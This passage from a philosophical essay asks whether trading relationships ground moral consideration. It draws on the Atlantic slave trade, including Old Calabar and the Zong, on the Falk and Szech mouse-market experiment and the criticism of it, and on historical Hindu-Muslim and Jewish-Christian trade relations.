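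Many captives had been farmers or craftsmen who bought and sold things in their own markets, and they were as able to trade as the men who sold them. If "can trade" includes what a person could do in different circumstances, the sufficiency claim correctly implies that the captains owed the captives consideration. But the trade the captains actually had gave them an incentive to respect the sellers and to ignore the same ability in the captives.

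Trading partners could also be enslaved. In 1767, at Old Calabar in what is now Nigeria, the captains of English slave ships invited leading men from one trading town aboard, supposedly to help settle a quarrel with a rival town. The English then joined the rivals in attacking them. Two of the survivors, slave traders themselves and relatives of the town's ruler, were enslaved in the Caribbean. They eventually reached England and regained their freedom with help from a Bristol slave trader who knew them, a business contact that other captives on the same ships lacked. They then went home.

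The price of a captive gave the captain a reason to keep him alive, but about one in seven captives died during the crossing. In 1781 the crew of the slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 people overboard, and the owners claimed the insurance on them as lost cargo. A captain who looked after his captives to get a better price was also treating them as stock, like a farmer who keeps his hens healthy only for their eggs.

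### Mice, money and people outside the bargain

The slave trade raises the question of whether buying and selling makes people care less about anyone who isn't a party to the deal. Armin Falk and Nora Szech, two German economists, tested this in Bonn in 2012 with 787 participants, who could take money in exchange for letting a mouse be killed. The instructions, as quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), included the words "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care". The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed. They were young and healthy, and a mouse that was spared could expect to live for about two years.

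Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die or refuse the money and save the mouse. Others bargained in pairs. A seller held a mouse, and if she and a buyer agreed on a price, they divided 20 euros and the mouse died. In a third version, several buyers and sellers traded in a larger market.

Of those who decided alone, 45.9 per cent let a mouse die for 10 euros. In the larger market, 75.9 per cent were willing to do so for that amount or less. In the summary reprinted by Faunalytics (2015), Falk and Szech add that the price of a mouse's life fell steeply in the larger market. Whether people decided alone or in a market made little difference when the goods had no moral significance.

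Falk's explanation, in *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that markets give people an excuse: "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." The excuse can be true. Suppose nine sellers each have a mouse, and seven buyers want one each. If all the other sellers are willing to trade, one seller's refusal saves nothing, because seven mice will die anyway. She might still have a reason to refuse, just as a man might refuse to join a firing squad that has enough volunteers. But she loses what was probably the main reason for many people, that refusing would save a life.

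Critics doubted that the experiment had isolated the effect of markets. *Morals and Markets*, a response in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, objects that the experimenters changed more than one thing at a time and that participants may have reacted to how the choice was presented. It also questions whether a laboratory can simulate a market at all.

The people who decided alone did so once, while the traders went through several rounds. Later experimenters reproduced the original difference between the two groups, but when they had people decide alone repeatedly, moral restraint declined even without a market. The experimenters concluded that repetition, rather than buying and selling, had caused the effect.

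Falk and Szech let each participant trade at most one mouse, whereas real merchants can usually make as many deals as they like. In another experiment, each person could trade several units. A single trader with few scruples could then take up the deals that many others refused, and moral restraint in the market eroded completely.

So the original experiment is not good evidence that trade itself makes people callous. Its result is still worrying for those outside the bargain, because repetition may be what weakened people's restraint, and most trade involves repetition. A slave merchant in Liverpool could fit out a ship every year. But this would be a danger of routine, which trade shares with many other kinds of work. A prison guard, for example, can repeat cruel acts without selling anything.

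The Bonn experiment tested how people treat a third party over a short session, while Jha studied how trading partners and their descendants treated each other over centuries. Both findings could be right, because trade might make a Hindu weaver more considerate towards the Muslim who ships his cloth without making him more considerate towards the camel that carries it to the harbour.

### Causes of good treatment and reasons for it

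If better studies removed these doubts and showed that trade between two peoples halves the violence between them, that would be a good reason to open ports and lower tariffs. It would also support the incentive claim, that trade gives the stronger side a selfish reason to behave well. But it wouldn't show that the weaker side is owed good treatment because it trades, just as finding that street lights halve assaults wouldn't show that people have a right to safety because of street lights.

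Suppose a Jewish family in a newly Protestant German city has lent money to its neighbours for years, and a Christian then opens a lending business across the street at the same rates. If the family's usefulness was the reason its neighbours shouldn't drive it out, that reason is now weaker, even though the family would lose the same house and the same friends. The new competition may help explain why the neighbours expel the family, but it doesn't make the expulsion any more excusable.

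A strict contractarian may refuse to separate the two questions. He can say that people's reasons come from their interests, so the neighbours' reasons change when their interests do. He could still object to the expulsion because the family might be able to do other useful work, or because Gauthier's limit on unfair bargaining positions might cover them. But as Clara's case showed, neither objection helps people with whom nobody expects to bargain.

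The history also makes it hard to treat usefulness as a neutral standard. The guilds had forced Jews out of other trades, and the Church had kept Christians out of lending. Christians had largely decided which work Jews could do, and some then persecuted Jews once others could do that work too. As in Buchanan's objection about disability, who could contribute depended on how people had designed their society.

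Someone who thinks trade matters morally could make the more modest claim that people learn about each other by trading. A Hindu shopkeeper who buys from a Bohra for ten years learns that the man keeps his word, worries about his children and hates being cheated. He might never have found this out if the two had lived in separate quarters behind locked gates, as people did in Ahmadabad. This is probably one of the best things about trade. But the Bohra was already worrying about his children before the shopkeeper met him, and a Bohra in another town, whom the shopkeeper will never trade with, worries about his children too.

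Jha's findings suggest that people can keep a habit of tolerance long after its original cause has gone. Suppose a Hindu in Surat hid a Muslim neighbour from a mob in 1900. He may have learned this tolerance because his ancestors had needed Muslim ships. If asked why he did it, though, he would have said that the mob was going to kill the man, and would hardly have mentioned the ships.
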